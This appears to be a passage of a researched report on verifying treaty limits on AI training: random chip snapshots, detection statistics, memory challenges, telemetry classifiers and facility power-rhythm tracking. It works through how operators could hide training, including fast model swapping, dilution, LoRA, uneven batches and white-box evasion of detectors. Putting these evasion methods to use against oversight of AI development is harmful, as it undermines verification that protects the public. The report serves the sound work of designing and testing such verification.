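An operator that can't forge a convincing record may try to train when no record is being made. Suppose each chip's firmware saves a copy of its memory at midnight every night. The operator can replace the forbidden model with a permitted one a few minutes earlier and switch back afterwards, so every saved copy will be genuine but contain only the permitted model. The run loses a few minutes a day, and the forbidden model still learns as much from each token.

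Random checks prevent an operator from timing training to fall between them only if the time of one check gives no clue to the time of the next. If the verifier checks once a day at a random hour, an operator that notices the check knows it can train unchecked for the rest of the day, which is 12 hours on average. A safer rule gives every moment the same small chance of a check, regardless of when the last one happened. The verifier can then publish the average rate, as long as nobody can predict the individual checks.

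### Shavit's snapshots

Shavit's 2023 proposal was the first worked-out design of this kind. At every tick of a chip's clock, the firmware has a tiny chance of taking a snapshot. To take one, it briefly freezes the chip, copies the weights in the chip's memory to the operator's storage, and hashes the copy. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a piece of the model. The hash stays in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the verifier trusts. In Shavit's examples, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average.

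The operator reports these hashes along with hashed training records that explain where the weights came from. The verifier can test those records by rerunning the training they describe. Inspectors also examine a random sample of chips, either in the data center or at a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number to make sure the operator still has it, compare its stored hashes with the reported ones, and look for tampering. They need to handle the chips because an operator with unlimited physical access could defeat the firmware, but most ways of doing so leave damage that inspectors can see. The verifier also needs a complete registry of chips to sample from.

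Snapshots slow training even for honest operators, because the other chips in a synchronized run may have to wait while one of them saves its weights. At Shavit's rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips takes 1,000 snapshots a day. If each one stops the whole run for a second, the run loses about 17 minutes a day, or 1.2%. A cluster of 100,000 chips would lose almost 12%, so it would need a lower rate or a way to take snapshots without stopping the whole run.

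The firmware also can't easily distinguish model training from a climate simulation. Until somebody solves that problem, Shavit would exempt some chips from snapshots, so the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### How many checks are enough?

Let f be the share of chip-time that goes into undeclared training. A check of a random chip at a random moment finds this training with probability f and misses it with probability 1 − f. If the verifier makes n independent checks, all of them miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

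P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 5% and the verifier makes 60 checks, P is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Ninety checks raise it to 99%. These figures assume that every check made during training detects it. If only half do, the effective f is 2.5%, and P for 60 checks falls to 78%.

Shavit's sampling rule solves the same formula for n and calculates f from the size of run that the verifier wants to catch:

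n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f), where f = (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−λ × M))

H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP a chip can perform in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. The run therefore needs H/(aT) of the operator's C chips. The last factor is the chance that a chip in the run took at least one snapshot in the M days between inspections, given an average of λ snapshots a day. If a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average and inspections are monthly, this chance is 95%.

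A year-long run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP needs 314 H100s at full speed. If the operator owns 100,000, f is about 0.3%, and the verifier has to inspect 771 chips over the year for a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit calculates the number of inspections for other cases too:

| Size of a year-long run (FLOP) | Operator owns 1,000 chips | Operator owns 100,000 chips | Operator owns 10 million chips |
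|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

The guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there and stayed within the rules. To enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would therefore set H at half that amount. For an operator with 100,000 chips, this means about 15,000 inspections a year. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 15 inspectors would be enough.

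Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors would be enough to catch training runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Together, these chips would have about twice the computing power that Epoch AI estimated the world had in December 2025.

An operator gains little by training on fewer chips for longer. Each chip is less likely to be in the sample, but the run goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that even stretching a run to 100 times its original length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips. But several operators could each lend a few chips to a shared run. The verifier would then have to treat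 them as one operator with a much larger stock, and the table shows how quickly that raises the number of inspections.

### Correlated checks, advance notice and small runs

The formula can be badly wrong if the checks aren't independent. Suppose an operator trains on its whole cluster 5% of the time. If the verifier checks 60 chips at the same instant, either all of them are training or none are, so the chance of catching the training is 5%, not the 95% the formula gives. The same 60 checks would work well against an operator that trains on 5% of its chips all the time. Since the verifier doesn't know which pattern to expect, it should pick both the chips and the times at random, as Shavit's design does.

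Checks can also all miss the same disguise. If one disguise in five always evades the detector, no number of checks will raise the average chance of detection above 80%. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a disguise that hid training in 73% of five-minute power readings and went undetected for a full day in 13% of runs. If the day's 288 readings had been independent, practically every run would have been detected.

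Advance notice reduces the number of checks that can detect training. If the operator learns of half the 60 checks in time to clear its chips, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 79%. If only ten checks come as a surprise, it falls to 40%. Cankaya applies a rule from cryptography, under which cheating is deterred if the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. At 95%, the loss must be slightly larger than the gain, but at 40% it must be more than 2.5 times as large.

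Smaller hidden runs take many more checks to catch. On the cluster of 10,000 H100s from the first section, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP uses about a third of the chip-time over 90 days, and eight independent checks have a 95% chance of catching it. Reaching the same chance takes about 90 checks for a run of 10^24 FLOP and about 920 for one of 10^23 FLOP, the draft treaty's cap on further training of an existing model.

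### How quickly can a cluster switch jobs?

How much notice an operator needs before a check depends partly on how fast it can move a model off the chips and back. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights. If training a model of that size keeps a four-byte copy of each weight and two four-byte running averages for the optimizer, and the operator can recreate everything else, it has to store and later reload 12 bytes per weight, or 4.9 terabytes in total.

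That is not much data for a large cluster. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each, so each server has to store only 3.9 gigabytes. In *Memory Wipes*, a post from the engineering firm Amodo Design, samdorey tested a drive with an advertised write speed of 4 gigabytes per second. At that speed, each server would finish in about a second. In a small cluster of 128 H100s, each server has to store about 304 gigabytes, which would take 76 seconds. But the drive slowed down after about the first 12 gigabytes and averaged only about 0.17 gigabytes per second over a full terabyte. At that average, the small cluster would need half an hour.

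The operator also has to load the permitted model. If that model is the same size and uses two bytes per weight, it takes up 810 gigabytes, and each pair of servers needs its own copy. Each server takes about 40 seconds to read its half at 10 gigabytes per second. On the large cluster, loading the permitted model takes longer than storing the hidden one. These estimates exclude the time to restart software across thousands of machines, which could easily be the longest part.

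Suppose that switching away from training and back takes a total of four minutes. The share of throughput lost is the switching time divided by the length of each training session, so it is 0.3% for day-long sessions, 7% for hour-long ones and 80% for five-minute ones. The switching does not affect how well the model learns. An operator that knows the timetable can therefore avoid the checks with very little loss if its sessions are long.

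A snapshot that freezes the chip immediately leaves no time for a switch. If an outside server orders the snapshot, the operator might have time, because it could delay the order until it had swapped the weights. Shavit leaves this problem unsolved. Unannounced inspectors face a similar problem. Walking from the gate to the machines takes longer than the fastest of these switches, so they would have to rely on records made before they arrived.

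### Leaving no room for a hidden model

A hidden model has to be stored somewhere while the chips do permitted work. Memory-occupancy challenges, the timed memory tests in Cankaya's system, are meant to leave no room for it by filling memory with the verifier's random data. The time limit is there to stop the operator from keeping that data elsewhere.

According to Cankaya, a server takes 70–200 nanoseconds to read its own main memory, 1–2 microseconds to fetch data from another server, and at least 3 microseconds to read from a very fast drive. A precise enough timer could distinguish these cases, but Cankaya knows of no experiment that has done so between servers.

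The operator might also discard the data and recalculate it when asked. samdorey describes a way to prevent this by making recalculation too slow. Sending enough random data to fill a rack would take 2–3 hours over a typical link, so the machines generate it from a short key through a long series of hash calculations. In the test setup, recalculating one piece took at least 65,536 hashes, but the processor could do only about 41,000 in the millisecond allowed for a reply.

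From these tests, samdorey estimates that filling the memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the verifier also fills the drives. Filling only the memory once a day would take up about 3% of an honest operator's time, while filling the drives too would leave no time for anything else. But the verifier can't safely skip the drives, or fill one machine after another, because the operator could move the hidden model to whatever hasn't been filled.

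Some memory always has to hold the operating system. samdorey expects to reduce this to less than one gigabyte per system. If each of the 1,250 servers in the large cluster reserved one gigabyte, the total would be more than a terabyte, enough to hold the 810 gigabytes of weights but not the full training state.

These challenges are harder to use while the chips are working. A pair of servers running the 405-billion-weight model has about 470 gigabytes of memory left over, much of which it needs for users' conversations. Across the large cluster, the leftover memory totals about 290 terabytes, or 60 times the hidden run's training state. The verifier can't fill that memory with random data without disrupting the service.

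*notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note whose author warns that it probably contains major errors, proposes a test for idle chips. The verifier keeps sending short questions, and each answer requires a calculation over a whole block of random data held in the chip's memory. Fetching missing data from a drive would take too long, because an H100 reads its own memory about 300 times faster than a drive. The author is less sure that the test would stop the operator from passing the calculation to an ordinary processor and freeing the AI chip for other work. The note also sketches a version for chips doing useful work, but it depends on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow to use.

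### How much time does each method leave unobserved?

Shavit compares chip inspections with those under the START treaties, which let American inspectors examine Russian missiles at random. But an operator can move a model out of a cluster much faster than a country can move a missile, so random visits to data centers provide weaker evidence unless the machines also keep records.

| Method | Time left unobserved | What the operator can still exploit |
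|---|---|---|
| Random snapshots | Ten days on average for one chip, but only 86 seconds across a cluster of 10,000 | Runs too small for the number of inspections |
| Continuous logs | None while the log is running | Work that the log doesn't cover or the verifier misinterprets |
| Cumulative counters | None, but the total doesn't show when the work happened or what it was | Error in the total that the verifier expects |
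| Surprise inspections | Everything between visits, and the minutes before inspectors reach the machines | Fast switching |

A cumulative counter, such as an energy meter that the verifier reads once a month, includes hidden work whenever it happens. As in compute accounting, the operator can hide only as much work as fits within the margin of error, whether it does that work all at once or a few minutes at a time.

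Continuous logs can leave smaller margins if the operator can't forge them. Baker and colleagues expect functions built into the chips to eventually be the most precise option. The network taps of Cankaya and colleagues also leave no safe moment for hidden training, because the verifier chooses which traffic to sample only afterwards. The more of the sampled traffic that matches declared work, the less likely it is that the cluster had enough spare time and computing power for a hidden run. An operator under this kind of monitoring has little reason to wait for a gap and would do better to make its training look like permitted work.

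## Can training be hidden among inference on monitored chips?

A company that runs a popular chatbot keeps thousands of chips busy with inference all day, which the rules described so far allow. An operator like this can try to hide training among the inference by running it on the same chips between users' requests. The verifier then has to use telemetry to tell the two apart.

### Interleaving and dilution

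Interleaving means alternating the same chips between training and permitted work. Dilution is a stronger form in which permitted work takes up most of the time, so any short stretch of readings covers only a little training.

Both slow the hidden run, because a chip that is answering users isn't training. If training gets a tenth of the chip-time, the run takes ten times as long. On the cluster of 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP would then take about a month, and one of 10^26 about eight years. The run also suffers smaller losses. The hidden model's training state has to share memory with the model that serves users, or be moved in and out at every switch. In a synchronized run, one chip busy with a request can also keep all the others waiting.

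Mixing training with inference doesn't make the gradients less accurate, so it doesn't impair learning unless the operator also changes the training method. The operator could, for example, switch to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lighter method that keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA leaves a fainter trace, but it can change the model only in limited ways.

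In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured how much disguising training slows it on one Nvidia H200 chip. Diluting ordinary training with decoy inference cut training speed by 48–56%, so the same data took about twice as long. Diluted LoRA was 34–69% slower than ordinary training of all the weights. The inference in these tests was useful only as a disguise, but an operator with real customers gets paid for inference, so the main penalty for that operator is delay.

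### Nine readings a second

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a chip's standard counters can expose such disguises. They read nine counters once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the host computer. Reading these counters doesn't slow the chip or reveal anyone's code, weights or data. Profiling each operation would show more, but one such system makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

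The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200, a newer data-center chip than the H100. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were other workloads, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

The detector is a random forest, a program in which many decision trees (here 400) vote on the answer. It usually classifies 30 seconds of readings at a time. It uses patterns over time because the type of computation alone doesn't distinguish training well enough. Of the 286 other set-ups that Rahman and Tajdari tried, mostly inference, 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training.

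Across all runs, the detector was 98.2% accurate. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. It also recognized undisguised training on chip types missing from its examples, with at least 99.4% accuracy.

### Disguises the detector hasn't seen

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises, 20 families in all, and then retrained the detector on them. After training on examples of a disguise, the detector caught that disguise every time.

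A real operator won't supply examples of its disguise in advance, so leave-one-strategy-out testing is more informative. The tester removes one family of disguises from the detector's examples, trains the detector on the rest, and measures how often it detects the removed family. The tester repeats this for each family. The table compares these results with those of a detector trained without any examples of disguised training.

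| Round | New disguises | Detected without any disguised examples | Detected with examples of other disguises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip is | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining earlier disguises | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Disguising training across a server | 72–100% | At least 99.6% |
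| 5 | White-box disguises | Not tested | 43–87% |

The average in the last column is 95.2% for the 18 families that aren't white-box, and 92.2% for all 20. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% as the average for unseen disguises, but that figure is the overall accuracy, which is a different measure. Even the correct average overstates how well the detector would do, because an operator can choose the disguise that works best. The detector caught only 59% of the training that kept chip use low, even though that evader knew nothing about the detector's internals.

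The result for several chips is encouraging because large models need many chips. These chips must exchange data during training, which leaves its own pattern. But the evaders in those tests had no access to the detector's internals either.

The white-box detection rate ranged from 43% for diluted LoRA to about 87% for disguised training of whole models. LoRA is poorly suited to building a new model from scratch, so the 87% figure is the better guide to a large secret run. The 43% figure matters more for rules on modifying an existing model, such as the draft treaty's cap on further training.

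All these runs were tiny compared with those the rules cover. The largest used eight chips in one server, and the 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each on average. The evaders used standard training software and didn't rewrite the low-level programs that run on the chip. The tests also left out inference services that answer many users at once, which would be the main innocent activity in a data center where an operator might try this. The detection and false-alarm rates could both be quite different there.

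Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the counters' readings are genuine, but an operator who controls the software could falsify them unless protected firmware signs them. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for signals that would remain usable without trusted counters.

### False alarms across 10,000 chips

The detector's false-alarm rate of 3.06% applies to every 30-second window on every chip. In a fully compliant cluster of 10,000 chips, the detector would wrongly flag about 306 chips in each window, which adds up to about 880,000 false alarms a day.

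Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 chips are secretly training, roughly the number needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. At the detector's overall rate of 98.9%, it correctly flags 297 of them in each window. It also flags about 297 of the 9,700 chips that are not training, so half of the alarms are false. If the operator's disguise lowers detection to 43%, about 130 of the alarms are correct and 297 are false.

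The detector produces a probability, and the verifier can trade false alarms against missed training by choosing how high that probability must be to count as an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to miss less training, and a cloud company to accept more missed training to avoid bothering its customers.

Combining readings over a day helps far more if the errors are random. A day has 2,880 windows, so a chip that did no training would collect about 88 flags and almost never more than 150. A chip that trained all day, with a 43% chance of detection in each window, would collect more than 1,200. The verifier could set the alarm threshold anywhere between those two counts and make very few mistakes.

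But the errors may not be random. If a particular kind of inference looks like training, the detector will flag it in every window. The same 3.06% could then mean that 306 chips running only inference are flagged all day, and monitoring them for a month wouldn't correct the error. Many chips could be affected at once, because a large service runs the same software on all of them. Kimpson and colleagues, who studied readings from a power meter outside the chips, warn that inference on large batches of stored requests can have a regular cycle like that of training. They also note that a background activity lasting for weeks could make a site's false alarms correlated.

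A verifier could respond to an alarm by re-executing some of that chip's declared work, which would clear an innocent job whatever its telemetry looked like. This would be safer than learning which innocent jobs trigger false alarms at each site and ignoring alarms that fit their pattern, because the operator could then make its training fit the same pattern.

Missed training can likewise stay undetected. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, described in the previous section, a test that accumulated evidence across windows caught 44% of the 200 disguised runs within an hour. But for 25 of the runs, the evidence didn't build up on average, so the test would never have caught them.

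### Does the energy use give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari reason that training uses three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens, because the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. They argue that an evader can spread this energy use over time but can't physically avoid it without giving up the training.

Training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, and inference takes 2. Training a model with 8 billion weights on one million tokens therefore takes 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP, the same as running inference with it on three million tokens. A verifier can't use a power reading to tell these jobs apart without also knowing how many tokens the chip processed, and none of the nine counters records that.

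Knowing the number of tokens still isn't enough to determine how much energy inference should use, because the energy per token varies. Chips usually answer many requests together in a batch, which spreads the energy needed to read the model's weights from memory over more tokens. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models in *Where Do the Joules Go?* and found that bigger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a 43- to 47-fold drop on one H100 when the batch grew from one request to 64.

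The kind of request also affects energy use. Chung and colleagues found that requests with images used up to 5.2 times as much energy per token as text alone, and requests with video up to 15 times as much. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) also concludes that energy depends on the size and shape of the requests. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared training and inference runs on Nvidia A100 chips and found that even runs of nearly equal length differed in energy by up to 6.6 times. Variation this large could easily hide a threefold difference.

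In practice, the difference may be less than threefold. Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 to 0.31 joules per token for inference on a B200 with Qwen 3 32B, an Alibaba model with about 32 billion weights. Training that model takes about 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts and peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% of peak it would use roughly 0.21 joules per training token. This rough estimate is near the middle of the range for inference. Generating text is inefficient because each new token requires another pass through the model's weights, so much of the energy goes into moving data.

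The version of the detector that Rahman and Tajdari would deploy first classifies a job as AI or not, then as training or not. The second step uses only how the readings for power, memory use and clock speed rise, fall and repeat. It leaves out their absolute levels, partly so that an evader can't fool it by imitating another chip's usual levels. Training seems to have a recognizable rhythm, so this version doesn't rely on the energy argument, but an operator may find the rhythm easier to change than the energy use.

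Energy use would be better evidence if the verifier had a reliable count of tokens. Cankaya's proposed system might supply one, because its network taps and advance records are meant to identify every forward pass. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* finds that power readings alone only weakly limit how much work an operator could hide, since the operator controls how much energy each operation takes. The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work and measure how much energy it should take. But then most of the evidence comes from compute accounting, and the power reading is a useful addition.

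### Will the evader know how the detector works?

Rahman and Tajdari call their white-box round a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator, stealing the detector, and designing its training to beat that exact program. The comparison is fair for a cloud tenant or a company under domestic regulation, as long as the cloud company or regulator keeps its detector secret.

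Between rival states, an evader would normally have white-box access to the detector. Neither state would accept accusations from a program it couldn't examine, since the program might be faulty, biased or designed to spy on it, so each would receive the detector as part of the agreement. Other verification proposals already assume openness. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the gateway device of Cankaya and colleagues as one "whose architecture is known to all parties involved". Rahman and Tajdari have also released their detector and invited others to defeat it.

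Even the 43–87% detection rate is too optimistic if the detector is open. It comes from a later version that Rahman and Tajdari had retrained on other white-box disguises and that the white-box evaders had never seen. The Round 4 detector, which the evaders had studied, caught as little as 6% of their training. An operator that receives every update under a treaty could likewise study the detector it faces. Rahman and Tajdari leave to future work whether further rounds would make the detector more robust or whether a white-box evader would always win.

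A verifier could publish the detector but keep secret which chips it will check and when. Secret timing helps against an operator that trains only when it thinks it isn't being checked, but not against one whose disguise works at any time. The remaining protection against that operator is the expense of the disguise. Rahman and Tajdari expect dilution and added idle time to be too expensive for the largest runs, though they didn't measure the penalty for white-box evaders, who know how the detector works. The expense might well deter a company trying to make money, but a state that wants the model for military reasons can buy more chips or wait.

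If the verifier keeps the readings, it can also recheck them with newer detectors, after researchers have discovered more disguises or a former employee has described the one the operator used. Nine numbers a second, at four bytes each, come to about 3 megabytes per chip per day, so 90 days of readings from 10,000 chips take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Detectors that don't exist yet are a much greater threat to an operator that needs to look compliant for years than to one that only needs to finish training before anyone notices.

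## Can the operator hide training from a power meter it does not control?

An operator that controls the software may be able to falsify the on-chip counters described in the previous section. The verifier can avoid that problem by clamping its own sealed meter onto the data center's incoming power cables.

Total energy only weakly limits how much work the operator could hide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* estimates that, in the worst case, an operator using Nvidia A100 chips could hide 1.16 times as much work as the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. The strictest extra checks reduce it to 5.9% of peak capacity. For the cluster of 10,000 H100s, that would still be about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days, more than four times the draft treaty's limit. The verifier can learn more from how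 the power changes from moment to moment.

### Why training has a rhythm

In each step of a synchronized run, all the chips compute at high power, then exchange gradients at lower power. Based on published measurements, Kimpson and colleagues assume that this cycle takes roughly a second, that computing fills 55–80% of it, and that power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Real swings can be larger. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) says a run on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating. Scher and Thiergart note that power use fluctuated by tens of megawatts when Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model.

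Chips doing inference also have busy and quiet moments, but these don't coincide. Requests arrive at random and can join or leave a batch at every token, and one server doesn't wait for another. Suppose the power draw of each of 10,000 chips rises and falls by 300 watts. The total swings by 3 megawatts if they all change together, but it typically varies by only about √10,000 × 300 watts, or 30 kilowatts, if they change independently, because most of the changes cancel out.

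### Following a rhythm that drifts

The rhythm of a real training run drifts, which makes it harder to find than a steady one. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and an overheated chip or a congested cable can slow the run by tens of percent for seconds to hours. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a test for one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs without drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

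The team therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint, wandering tone. It splits five minutes of readings at a time into overlapping 16-second pieces. In each piece, it measures how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies, relative to the typical strength in that piece. It then looks for the highest-scoring path through the pieces, taking one frequency from each. Strong swings raise a path's score, and jumps between frequencies lower it. If the highest score exceeds a limit, the method raises an alarm.

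A training rhythm that gradually speeds up or slows down still gets a high score because the tracker's path follows it. The random power swings of inference rarely form such a path. Kimpson and colleagues set the limit so that only 1% of simulated readings without a large training run would exceed it. At that limit, the tracker caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, however much their rhythm drifted. But a compliant data center would still set off about three false alarms a day.

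The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. An average over a full second would cover one whole rise and fall of a one-second cycle, so every reading would be about the same. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging. A meter that filters out fast changes before each reading would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Ordinary data-center equipment measures power too slowly. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster with 83,000 chips. Its power supplies average their readings over one second, and Meta logs the results only every few seconds.

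The tracker's frequency range may also be too narrow for some of the largest runs, since it covers only steps that take about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. If the cluster of 10,000 H100s trained a model with 400 billion weights on batches of 16 million tokens, each step would take 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or nearly ten seconds at 40% of peak speed. In a commercial power recording that Jensen and colleagues used, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. Kimpson and colleagues say that the verifier can search for slower rhythms by using longer pieces, but they tested only the narrower range.

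### Which disguises work?

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight disguises by a white-box evader, who also knows the meter's specifications. Five hid nothing from the tracker, including diluting the training with other work and filling the quiet phases with extra computation. Deliberately making the rhythm drift hid at most 3% of the five-minute readings. Random pauses hid up to 24%, but with a throughput overhead of 159%.

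Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded often. It leaves no regular cycle to follow, and because the chips stay busy, it has almost no throughput cost. The team tried two forms of it, with 200 simulated day-long runs of each:

| | First form | Strongest form |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute readings hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
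| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Learning cost in a small model | 267% | 93% |

The results for whole runs come from the cumulative test mentioned in the previous section, which is designed to have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. It wrongly flagged three of 2,000 compliant days, which makes it much more useful than a test that raises three false alarms a day.

Tracking every possible path instead of only the best one raised detection of the strongest form from 28% to 36% of readings. Kimpson and colleagues tested each disguise separately, so combining them might hide more.

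### Why uneven batches waste data

Varying the work per step means varying the batch size. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and a larger one gives a better estimate, but the improvement gets smaller as the batch grows. OpenAI researchers proposed a formula for this in 2018:

h(B) = B / (B + B_noise)

Here h(B) is the progress from one step with batch size B, as a fraction of the progress from a step with an exact gradient. B_noise, the gradient noise scale, is the batch size at which h(B) is one half.

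If B_noise is 10, two batches of 10 examples make 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 unit of progress. If the operator instead splits the same 20 examples into batches of 1 and 19, it gets 0.09 + 0.66 = 0.75 units, so it needs about a third more data to make the same progress. Each example contributes more in the small batch, but 95% of the data is in the large batch, where each extra example adds little.

Kimpson and colleagues trained a model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. Under the strongest disguise, the model learned only as much as an ordinary run learned from about 207 million tokens, so it needed 93% more tokens for the same learning. Adjusting other training settings to suit the uneven batches reduced this only to 81%. The first form of disguise needs more extra tokens because it also makes the average batch larger. For that form, the formula predicted 163% more tokens, but the experiment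 measured 267%, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Uneven batches could slow a large model's learning by a quite different amount. If the noise scale, B_noise, were 1,000 instead of 10 in the example, they would lose less than 1% of the progress. An operator could benefit from this only by using batches far smaller than the noise scale, which would require many more steps and exchanges between chips. We can't tell from a model with 30 million weights how much progress a developer of frontier models would lose.

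### A faster probe next to the chip

A meter at the building's entrance measures thousands of chips together. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and measured the current about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it hadn't been trained on. With 1/256 as many readings, it was still about 95% accurate.

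The clearest sign of training was the optimizer step, when a chip's power briefly drops because it is mostly moving data in and out of memory rather than calculating. This drop happens within each chip, so it should remain even if uneven batches destroy the cluster's rhythm, though Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test that disguise.

Four other disguises were each tested against a detector trained on examples of the other three. The disguises cut the number of training tokens processed per second by 28–69%, which the last column converts into throughput loss.

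| Disguise | Training detected | Tokens per second lost | Throughput cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer step | 100% | 28–56% | 39–126% |
| Slowing the training down | 100% | 39–42% | 64–72% |
| Diluting training with decoy inference | 99–100% | 48–56% | 93–128% |
| Diluting LoRA with decoy inference | 48–88% | 34–69% | 51–226% |

Diluted LoRA was hard to detect because the optimizer step took up only about 1% of each recording. When Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule specifically for the brief drop in power, detection rose to 98–100%.

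*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe to check whether a chip's current matched earlier recordings of the operator's declared work. Building this detector requires no examples of training or disguises. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second readings that contained hidden training. In a separate test, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

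However, the verifier has to make those earlier recordings on the operator's own chips. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm limit, the detector completely missed the best-hidden run, and no alarms on declared work revealed the fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly run known training to check that the alarm still works. The known training has to be hard to detect, because the faulty detector still flagged ordinary training.

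Both probe experiments used a single chip, and neither evader adapted its disguise to the detector. Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. Putting a probe on every chip would also require 10,000 probes for the cluster of H100s, instead of one meter at the entrance.

### Regular loads and irregular training

Other work can have the same rhythm as training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five activities that don't change any model, including a repeated non-AI calculation, inference requests sent at regular intervals, and the action of a chip's own power controller. They tried three detectors that combined several measures of rhythm, and each one classified every activity as training in at least 97% of cases, so an alarm doesn't prove that the operator trained anything. If the verifier uses Kimpson's later method, the operator can avoid such alarms by declaring the regular activity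 and letting inspectors record it.

The verifier also can't tell from the meter how large a training run is. If the rules allow small training runs or fine-tuning at a site, this permitted work will set off the alarm too.

In some training, the chips don't share a single power rhythm. In asynchronous training, they don't all keep in step, and detection in one simulation ranged from 47% to 100% depending on the detector. In low-communication training, each group of chips has its own rhythm. A meter for the whole site measures a mixture of these rhythms, so the verifier might need one meter per group. Scher and Thiergart expected that operators could fake or conceal power patterns with only a small loss of performance, partly by using distributed training.

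Kimpson and colleagues simulated all of their facility power readings, which is the biggest limit on their results. The training part is based on published measurements. The inference part is their own model, which they haven't compared with real readings, so the false-alarm rate could be wrong for an actual data center. Meta's experience confirms that power swings from training reach the scale of a whole site, but it doesn't show how often a large inference service would look like training.

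### Smoothing the power before it reaches the meter

A verifier can't treat smoothed power use as a sign of cheating, because data centers have an innocent reason to smooth it. Fast swings can damage generators and other grid equipment, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes proposed grid-connection requirements that would limit such swings.

Meta smooths its power draw with software that runs dummy calculations during the quiet phases. Ardestani and colleagues report that this "completely mitigated" the pulses from training and reduced performance by less than 3%, which would be a far smaller penalty than that of the disguises described so far. Yet in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, filling the quiet phases hid nothing from the tracker. The two results may be compatible, because Meta only needed to make the power swings safe for the grid,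 and the tracker may be able to follow much smaller ones. Neither team ran the tracker on smoothed power from a real cluster.

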